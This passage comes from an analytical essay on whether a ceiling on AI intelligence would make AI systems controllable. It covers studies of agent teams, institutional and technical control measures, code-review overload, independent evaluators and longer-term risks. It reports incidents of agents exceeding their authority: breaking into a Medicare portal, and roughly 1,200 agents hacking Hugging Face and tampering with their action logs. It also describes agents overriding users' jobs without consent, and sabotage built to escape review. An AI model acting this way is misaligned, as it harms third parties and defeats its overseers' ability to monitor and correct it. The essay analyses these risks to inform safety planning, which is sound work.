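With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse at working safely in teams.

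Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a harmful result when they found one. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained less in the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write a safety specification. That remedy is a hierarchy, and rival companies are unlikely to give a competitor's AI system authority over their own.

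*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to testing rival AI systems by giving each agent a different user to serve. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served every user, across 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

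Larger teams did not have many more active agents. When Sonnet 5 teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, so the average rose only from 3.3 to 4. The larger teams faced different scenarios, which may explain part of the drop in the shares.

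Some agents did intervene against others, though not to stop misconduct. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without those users' consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. The group usually got a better result when this happened. In another setting, where agents arranged a shared meal or trip, at least one agent overrode a user's request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model.

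In a simulated clinic, stricter instructions on booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Separate agents can therefore work well together when somebody gives them a clear procedure. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that when agents meet in systems that no one designed, nobody may be able to provide a leader or instructions.

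Neither study included a misaligned agent that was trying to hide its actions, or rivals told to expose one another. The results suggest that agents will not check one another just because there are many of them. They are also mildly reassuring about collusion, since agents that struggle to share a budget would probably struggle to organise a conspiracy, although clear procedures and a leader could help them conspire too. A more direct test would put one misaligned agent among systems from competing companies, reward the others for exposing it, and count how often they exposed it and how often they joined it.

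## Could human institutions keep AI systems in check?

The AI teams in these experiments worked better when they had clear procedures or one agent in charge of safety. Human institutions also set procedures and assign responsibility for safety in companies and governments, even though a large company knows more and works faster than any official who supervises it. Aviation inspectors can ground an unsafe aircraft even though none of them could design a jet engine alone. If institutions can restrain companies and governments, perhaps they can restrain AI systems too.

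Human institutions keep people and companies in check partly by dividing authority, so that the employee who requests a payment cannot also approve it. They also demand evidence, so a drug company has to test a new drug in trials that a regulator can check. Companies that break the rules risk fines or the loss of a licence, and their managers risk prison.

Demanding evidence is the safeguard that depends least on a ceiling, because checking a result can be much easier than discovering it. A regulator can count how many patients recovered without knowing how the company found the drug. A ceiling matters here only if, without one, an AI system could fake the records too well for anyone to notice. Divided authority depends more on a ceiling, since requiring two signatures offers little protection against a system that can persuade or impersonate both signatories.

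The fine needed to deter an offender depends on how well the offender can hide. Suppose a company can make $10 million by breaking a rule, and regulators catch one breach in five. A fine deters the company only if it exceeds $50 million. If an AI system hid the breaches so well that regulators caught only one in a thousand, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, which few companies could pay. A ceiling on how well AI systems can hide breaches would keep the necessary fine at a level companies could pay.

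AI systems also differ from companies in ways that a ceiling would not change. A fine would do little to deter a system that owns nothing. Companies are made up of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or testify in court. A company that replaced its staff with copies of one AI system would have far fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Between full trust and approving every action

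In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how people could control advanced AI without relying on its good intentions. They divide the feared loss of control into two steps. First, an AI system gains power, meaning the ability to change its environment, as it becomes more capable. Second, enough power leads to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can intervene at the first step and keep capable systems from becoming powerful, just as a brilliant accountant cannot empty a bank account she has no access to. In their view, people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing this, so they focus on alignment, which tries to ensure that even a very powerful system would not act against human interests.

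They describe two common approaches as opposite extremes. One leaves safety decisions entirely to the AI system while it runs. The other has a person approve every action, which removes most of the benefit of automation. They expect that person to start approving actions without reviewing them, or the company to lose out to a less careful rival.

Many tools lie between these extremes, and an AI agent that pays a hospital's bills can illustrate them. An audit tests the agent before deployment and periodically afterwards, for example by having it process last year's invoices. Monitoring alerts staff when the agent does something unusual, such as paying a new supplier at three in the morning. A fail-safe puts the agent into a safe state when something breaks, for example by stopping payments if it loses contact with the accounts. A circuit breaker halts it automatically at a preset limit, such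 as $1 million in a day. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access it needs, so it can pay approved suppliers but cannot add one. Reversible actions let people correct mistakes. For example, the hospital could hold each payment for 24 hours so that someone can cancel it.

Narayanan and Kapoor list other safeguards, including mathematical proofs that critical code does what it should, agents that refer risky decisions to a person, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

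A more intelligent agent could not spend money that the bank refuses to release, but it might be better at making a fraudulent invoice look normal or breaking into the software that enforces the limit. So although the argument allows capabilities to keep rising, it still has to assume a ceiling on the returns to intelligence, or at least human defenders who keep pace with AI.

Companies also need a reason to use these tools. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where regulators could revoke a company's licence. Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence, which they think was a big part of why it fell behind. Their example of failure is social media. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. AI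 systems whose harms are hard to trace would escape this kind of pressure whether or not the returns to intelligence had a ceiling.

The essay also assumes that organisations will try AI systems on less important work before trusting them with important decisions. The AI Futures Project doubts this because it expects the least cautious users to determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that such use has mostly bypassed institutions. A hospital's safeguards don't help if a doctor consults a chatbot on her own phone.

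### Whose side are the agents on?

The AI Futures Project accepts control as a strategy for the early stages but argues that some opponents are too strong for ordinary security. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password will probably stop everyone else, but Mossad would find another way in.

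According to the AI Futures Project, ordinary computer security relies on three assumptions that a hostile superintelligence would violate. The first is that defenders know some parts of their system, such as the spam filter, are not working against them. The second is that attackers will spend less on any one target than a state could. The third is that hackers, even if they avoid arrest, cannot escape or transform the legal order that forbids hacking. Spy agencies work under harsher conditions, since even with good computer security the CIA has to worry that its employees may be Russian spies. The AI Futures Project concludes that the better strategy is to avoid creating an AI system whose goals include harming people.

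If the ceiling were near the assisted-human level, no single system could easily outwit the police and the courts, so the legal order would probably survive. But human-level agents can be formidable as a group. Mossad's employees are human, for example, and the agency is formidable because it has money, time, many specialists and a state behind it. Many copies of a human-level AI system could have most of those advantages.

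A low ceiling also wouldn't reveal which agents are loyal. Human intelligence was enough for Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, to spy for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The FBI survived, so institutions can evidently tolerate some disloyal members, but it helps that most of the others are loyal.

Suppose 1% of an agency's staff are spies, and releasing a secret file requires the signatures of two employees chosen at random. Both signatories will be spies about once in 10,000 cases. Then suppose the agency replaces its staff with copies of one AI model, which has a 1% chance of being misaligned. If all the copies share the same aims, the chance that both signatories are misaligned is 1%, a hundred times higher, and if they are misaligned, so are all the other copies. A ceiling on the returns to intelligence does not change this calculation, though using models from different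 developers could reduce the risk.

If the ceiling is moderately above the level of assisted humans, barriers that do not depend on officials' judgement, such as the 24-hour delay on payments, might still work for a while. The AI Futures Project's objection applies in full if the ceiling is far above that level.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

Even loyal and competent supervisors can fall behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI. They submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

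| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests the company had at the start, it later had 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers as a group were therefore doing more careful work, but far more code had no human review.

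Human review became more of a rubber stamp here too, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality and no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. But they acknowledge that such measures miss many defects. The measures would be even less likely to reveal sabotage, because a misaligned system would try to write changes that nobody would see a reason to reverse.

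*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for those that did was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight, which suggests that a few prolific people caused much of it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had AI agents, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before then, so automation explains only part of the difference between them and other contributors.

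Companies are already using AI reviewers to help developers keep up with code review. But in a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who had not. The teams with the longest backlogs may have been the most likely to adopt it, so this does not prove that AI review is useless.

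A ceiling on intelligence would not slow AI systems down or reduce their number. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that where people are too slow, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they can automate the fast parts and keep control of the whole. But the company's reviewers were fast enough to handle any one change, and fell behind because there were so many. A low ceiling would make AI review easier, because the reviewer would not have to check the work of a much more capable AI author, but people would still need to know that the reviewer was acting in their interests.

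People can also choose more carefully which changes to read. If only 5% of 310 pull requests could affect passwords, payments or monitoring, people would need to study about 16 closely. Like the simulated chokepoints, this selective review concentrates delay on the steps that matter most. It fails if an AI system can make a dangerous change look harmless, but a ceiling on the returns to intelligence would limit how well the system could do that.

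### Authorities who find out late

Institutions can punish only the breaches they hear about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). It had been researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to show what happened next:

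| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

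OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in, through a review of billions of training and test runs. It then waited at least 29 days to tell the government. It wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Officials then took about another week to inform the prime minister's office. The prime minister complained about the slow disclosure, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

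OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or other personal information, but a more harmful breach could have gone unreported for just as long. Much of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the incident, and a ceiling on the agent's intelligence would not have shortened that part of it.

A legal deadline might have made OpenAI report the incident sooner. European Union law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data once they know about it. A similar rule for AI incidents would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. But the rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the incident. That would take better monitoring, and a ceiling on the returns to intelligence would help with monitoring only if it limited how well an AI system could hide what it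 had done.

Governments are also slow to make rules. Australia set up a taskforce after the breach and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reports, AI agents in June 2027 will manage tasks about ten times as long as in June 2026. A ceiling would help legislators a good deal, because once AI systems had reached it, a law written for them would not soon have to cover far more capable ones.

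### Inspectors who depend on their hosts

Outsiders who work inside an AI company might learn of problems sooner. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators and compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

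Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

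METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and described what was missing, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

METR has also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

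SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued two months earlier that METR could not keep Anthropic in check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The public disagreement in November is some evidence that those ties have not silenced METR. But it does not resolve the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

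OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx notes that none of the assessors can read employees' internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

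The rules on publication are stricter for anything an employee says. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish such information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under these terms, an assessor who had heard about the Medicare breach from an employee in August could not have published it on that employee's word alone.

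A ceiling might let evaluators publish more. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If every developer had reached the same ceiling, rivals would have less to gain from that information, although they might still want cheaper ways to build equally capable systems. A ceiling would not make evaluators independent, because their independence depends on who grants them access and who can withdraw it. It would still take a law to stop a company from ending that access.

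## Which dangers would remain under a ceiling?

Several dangers would remain even under a low ceiling on intelligence, because the ceiling would not limit the number or speed of AI systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world may not respond that quickly.

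In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's computers could run enough AI models to do the work of 20 million researchers. The computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. They allow for a tenfold error either way, and assume that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power to run as today's.

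### How much can many copies do?

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a system that is no cleverer than a good engineer, each at 20 times human speed. If their labour adds up, they do the work of 2 million people. If output grows only with the square root of effort, they achieve about 1,400 times as much as one person.

Some jobs also contain steps that nobody can divide. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to AI agents. If N workers can share a fraction p of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, the greatest possible speed-up is

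1/((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95% of a task can be done in parallel, even infinitely many workers would finish it only 20 times faster than one worker. AI copies that think 20 times faster can also speed up the sequential part, unless it consists of waiting for a physical process.

| Kind of job | Output of the 100,000 copies, compared with one person |
|---|---|
| Labour adds up | 2,000,000 times |
| Output grows with the square root of effort | about 1,400 times |
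| 5% of the job is thinking that has to happen in sequence | about 400 times |
| 5% of the job is waiting for a physical test | about 20 times |

Searching a million programs for a known kind of flaw belongs in the top row because each search is separate. Research usually belongs further down. A second team adds almost nothing if it discovers what the first team already has, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Identical copies are especially likely to duplicate each other's work because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

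Whether a team of current AI agents outperforms a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams did up to 9.2% better than a single agent at finding things on the web, but 39% to 70% worse at planning tasks in which each step constrained the next. The experiments used a fixed computing budget, so they don't show what a company could gain by running extra copies on extra computers.

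Large numbers of AI copies may also be a poor substitute for ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In its model, people must do the research tasks that AI cannot. If AI could do 90% of the tasks and every task were indispensable, unlimited copies would raise research output at most tenfold. The limit is about 370-fold under the paper's main assumption, that more work on one task can partly make up for less on another. A ceiling that left a tenth of research tasks to people would therefore eventually slow the growth of research output, but perhaps only after an enormous increase.

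The number of AI copies could keep growing long after the AI itself had stopped improving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a conservative scenario in which developers can no longer scale up training and AI does not speed up its own development. Even in that scenario, the total research effort of AI systems grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade.

### A fast climb to the ceiling

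People might have little time to adapt before AI systems reached the ceiling. Ord describes how an intelligence explosion could pass through four phases. At first, human researchers drive progress and capability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. As AI takes over the research, each cycle of building a better system gets shorter, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Eventually something, such as the time needed for a training run, stops the cycles from getting shorter, and growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. Growth slows and capability levels off only after this third phase.

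Chan and colleagues provide numbers for the second phase. They estimate that the quality of AI software now doubles about every 4.5 months, and that once AI does all the research, each doubling would take only 76% as long as the one before. Suppose the ceiling is ten doublings away, at 1,024 times the starting level:

| Pattern of growth | Months to reach the ceiling | Months for the last five doublings |
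|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 22.5 |
| Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| The same, but no doubling takes less than a month | 19 | 5 |

In the table's middle row, quality takes 14 months to reach 32 times the starting level, which is only 3% of the ceiling, and then covers the remaining 97% in three and a half months. A government that watched for a year before acting would have seen very little of the climb. The table leaves out the slowdown near the top, but the slowdown would mainly affect the last doubling or two. If the danger level were a tenth of the ceiling, the slowdown would come too late to help.

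Such an explosion may never happen. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates for three areas of AI research, and in two of them the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down instead. Those estimates also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, which may have made software research look more productive than it was. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting specialists gave a 20% chance that six years of progress would happen in two within the next few years, while superforecasters gave 8%. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was new, expected AI to pass human ability over several messy years, leaving people time to practise managing systems somewhat smarter than themselves.

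Unlike those factors, a ceiling is not a reason to expect slow research. An explosion could continue even after each copy had become as intelligent as it could be. Ord points out that many models of an intelligence explosion really describe a "labour explosion", in which AI systems become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous.

### Misuse

AI systems can give people skills they lack. Suppose 100 people in a country want to carry out a mass poisoning, and one person in 10,000 has the necessary expertise. The chance that any of the 100 has it is about one in a hundred. If an AI system could teach it to one in ten of them, there would be ten capable poisoners. The system would need no more knowledge than existing experts have. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, relied on trained chemists among its own members.

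However, a poisoner needs materials, equipment and practice as well as expertise, and may be caught while acquiring them. This is a good reason to expect fewer successful attacks than the arithmetic suggests, but it applies much less to hacking, where a computer may be all the equipment an attacker needs.

A ceiling would prevent misuse that required discoveries beyond its reach, such as an entirely new kind of weapon. It would do little to prevent misuse that relies on known methods, which would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall by at least a factor of four each year, even if the best systems stop improving. At a fourfold annual decline, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The simulated network attack that cost GPT-6.2 Astra $168 would cost about 4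 cents in six years.

A ceiling could also undermine one of the main safeguards, companies training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Once the best systems stop improving, models that anyone can download and modify could catch up with them, and refusals by the leading companies' models would then protect hardly anyone.

### Concentration of power

The people who own or control AI systems could also use them to dominate everyone else. Chan and colleagues argue that checks within and between governments and companies work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A ceiling would limit how far one actor could out-think the others, but an actor running far more copies of an AI system could still out-execute them.

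A ceiling near human level would not reduce the danger of a coup carried out with AI, because the AI systems would need to be only as capable as the people they replace. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Suppose a president planning a coup needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.6%. If AI systems that always obey replace 90 of the officers, the chance rises to 60%.

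The usual reply is that AI spreads quickly, so opponents would have it too. A ceiling strengthens this reply because whoever is behind can catch up in quality. Catching up would protect a country from a rival with a slightly better model more than it would protect citizens from their own government, which may control the police, the army and the largest computers. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law and giving citizens AI tools to detect and contest abuses. Whether an AI officer would refuse an illegal order depends on how it was trained and who is allowed to change that training.

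### Accidents

Luuk's example of the dictator shows that someone with authority can do harm without much intelligence. An AI system that controls payments or electricity can do serious damage through a simple mistake. If it makes 10 million decisions a day and gets 99.99% of them right, it still makes 1,000 mistakes a day.

Copies of one AI system can all make the same mistake at once. If 1,000 banks each have an independent 1% chance of badly misjudging a financial crisis, about ten will misjudge it, and the other 990 can absorb the losses. If they all rely on copies of one system, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will misjudge it together. The expected number of banks that misjudge the crisis is ten in both cases, but relying on one system could bring down the economy.

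Agents can also turn a routine task into a security incident without being superintelligent. According to Chan and colleagues, the Hugging Face incident involved about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents that were supposed to take hacking tests separately. Although nobody had asked them to attack a real company, they set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

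A sceptic could answer that engineers learn from accidents and that companies won't trust unreliable systems with important work for long. Aviation became very safe this way. A ceiling would help, since engineers could spend decades studying the faults of systems that had stopped changing, instead of starting again with each new model. But it might also keep AI systems from ever becoming reliable enough for some jobs. Whether accidents became more or less common would then depend on whether companies gave AI systems those jobs anyway.

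### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without an attack, a coup or an accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

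If AI systems could do the work that institutions now need people for, and do it more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to keep people satisfied. A general strike is a serious threat when labour accounts for 60% of the economy, but a government might wait it out if the figure were 5%. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that did not, and a country that kept humans in charge of its defences might fear falling behind its rivals, so each decision to replace people could be sensible on its own.

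Kulveit and colleagues see a similar change in culture. In the past, ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation no matter how much they harmed people.

The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the worst case, they would be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them. Either could happen even if no AI system were misaligned and each did what its owner asked.

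Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore resistance, which would slow it down. He expects people who see their jobs and influence disappearing to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, and the conflict could change or reverse the course of events. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so permanent disempowerment would require them to lose every realistic way of regaining influence.

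Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution could make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare such a state to countries that live on oil revenue and need their citizens' taxes less. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than they draw, since Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions have to come first.

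*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for legal protections to last if AI systems wanted the resources that people need. The AI systems would have to lose more from a conflict and the end of human help than they would gain by taking those resources. Suppose people need 10% of all resources. If AI systems would lose 8% without human help and 5% in a conflict, the total loss is 13%, so they do better by respecting the law. If human help becomes worth only 1%, the total falls to 6% and they do better by breaking it.

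Jedlička is right that nobody should treat the outcome as inevitable, and a gradual process gives people more chances to respond than a sudden takeover. But resistance is likely to work best early, while strikes still do economic damage and armies still depend on human soldiers. The early signs may also be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. People could also keep their jobs but lose influence within them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflected human values less well.

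A ceiling at the level of a competent worker would hardly weaken this danger, because an AI system that is only as good as a person can replace one if it costs less. A ceiling would help much more if it permanently left important work that only people could do. Employers and governments would then still need those workers, who could stop the economy by striking.

### Defenders under the same ceiling

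A ceiling would also limit the AI systems that people use to protect themselves. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already produced better solutions than human experts on one problem in safety research. If solving alignment required an insight above the ceiling, no AI system would ever find it, and people would have to live indefinitely with capable systems they could not fully trust. A low ceiling on prediction would make it harder for defenders to foresee an attack, but also for attackers to foresee the response.

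When both sides have reached the same ceiling, the outcome depends on how many resources each has and how hard its task is. Defenders of software could do well, because a ceiling limits which flaws anyone can find and so gives them a chance to fix them all. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a system at the ceiling could find, and each search has a 5% chance of finding each flaw. After 100 searches, defenders who fix everything they find have on average 0.6 flaws left, and an attacker who makes ten searches has a 21% chance of finding at least one. After 200 searches by the defenders, the attacker's chance falls to 0.14%. Without a ceiling, next year's model might find a hundred flaws that nobody could have found before.

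This assumes that searches are independent and that defenders install their fixes. If defenders use copies of one model, they may all overlook a flaw that an attacker can find with a different model. Many organisations are slow to update their software, and attackers can use a newly published fix to work out the flaw.

In biology, a ceiling could favour the attacker. As Chan and colleagues note, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and deliver them to each recipient. Suppose infections start from one case and double every week, and a vaccine takes 10 days to design and 90 to manufacture and distribute:

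| What AI can speed up | Days until the vaccine is available | Infections by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | about 20,000 |
| Design, which becomes instant | 90 | about 7,400 |
| Design, and a new method that halves the time for the rest | 45 | about 90 |

Faster design cuts infections by nearly two-thirds, but the new method prevents far more. If inventing it took more intelligence than the ceiling allowed, defenders would have to do without it, while the attacker could use an existing virus. Defenders could still prepare by stockpiling masks, building spare vaccine factories and improving ventilation, none of which requires a more intelligent AI system.

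## How much should safety plans rely on a ceiling?

Stockpiling masks and building spare vaccine factories would make sense with or without a ceiling, but other decisions depend on it. A government that counted on a low ceiling might let companies run AI agents behind ordinary computer security. One that expected no ceiling might keep the most capable systems off the internet. Planners can rely on the ceiling, ignore it, or treat it as one layer of protection among several.

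### When does it pay to prepare for a missing ceiling?

Let p be the probability that the ceiling lies below the danger level. If it doesn't, because it is too high or doesn't exist, assume a loss of 100. A hedge, meaning a precaution against being wrong about the ceiling, costs 1 and removes 30% of that loss. It helps only if the ceiling is missing, so its expected benefit is

0.3 × 100 × (1 − p) = 30(1 − p)

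The expected benefit is more than the cost as long as p, the probability of a protective ceiling, is below 1 − 1/30, or about 97%. Somebody who was 90% sure of a protective ceiling would still get back 3 on average by spending 1.

Other inputs give other thresholds:

| Assumption | The hedge pays if p is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 96.7% |
| The loss is 1,000 | 99.7% |
| The hedge costs 10 | 66.7% |
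| The hedge removes only 3% of the loss | 66.7% |
| A missing ceiling leads to the loss only one time in ten | 66.7% |
| The hedge costs 30 or more | it never pays |

The original example assumes that disaster is certain without a protective ceiling. This is too pessimistic, because the AI systems might be aligned or other defences might hold. How much people should spend therefore depends on how likely they think disaster is without a ceiling, as well as how likely they think a ceiling is. Someone who is 90% sure of a ceiling but thinks disaster is certain without one should buy the hedge, whereas someone who is sure there is no ceiling but puts the resulting chance of disaster at 2% should not, because the hedge would save only 0.6 on average.

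Ignoring the ceiling would also be a mistake. A hedge that costs 10 is worth buying if p is 50%, because it saves 15 on average. If p is 80%, it saves only 6 on average and isn't worth buying. The ceiling matters a great deal when deciding whether to take expensive precautions, but it has little effect on decisions about cheap ones.

### Safeguards that fail together

A plan with several safeguards can be much less safe than it looks if they all need the ceiling. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, independently, all fail together only 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the ceiling is missing and that an AI system then defeats all three. The chance of total failure becomes

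0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

or about 5.1%, which is fifty times higher. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely help, since the risk would stay just above 5%. A safeguard that did not need the ceiling would cut the risk to about 2.5% even if it failed half the time. One example is a laboratory machine that is physically unable to make more than a harmless quantity of anything.

Containment, a balance among AI systems and institutional checks all work better under a low ceiling, so a high ceiling would weaken all three parts of a plan that combines them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for similar shared weaknesses among techniques for aligning AI systems.

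Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, including extreme or sudden growth in capability. They think such growth could defeat most of the techniques. Training on human feedback breaks down when people can no longer tell whether an answer is good. Some developers hope that a weaker AI system can supervise the training of a stronger one, but this may not work if the new system is too far ahead. Another technique has two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, but Dung and Mai point out that gorillas could not judge a debate between people, however it was arranged.

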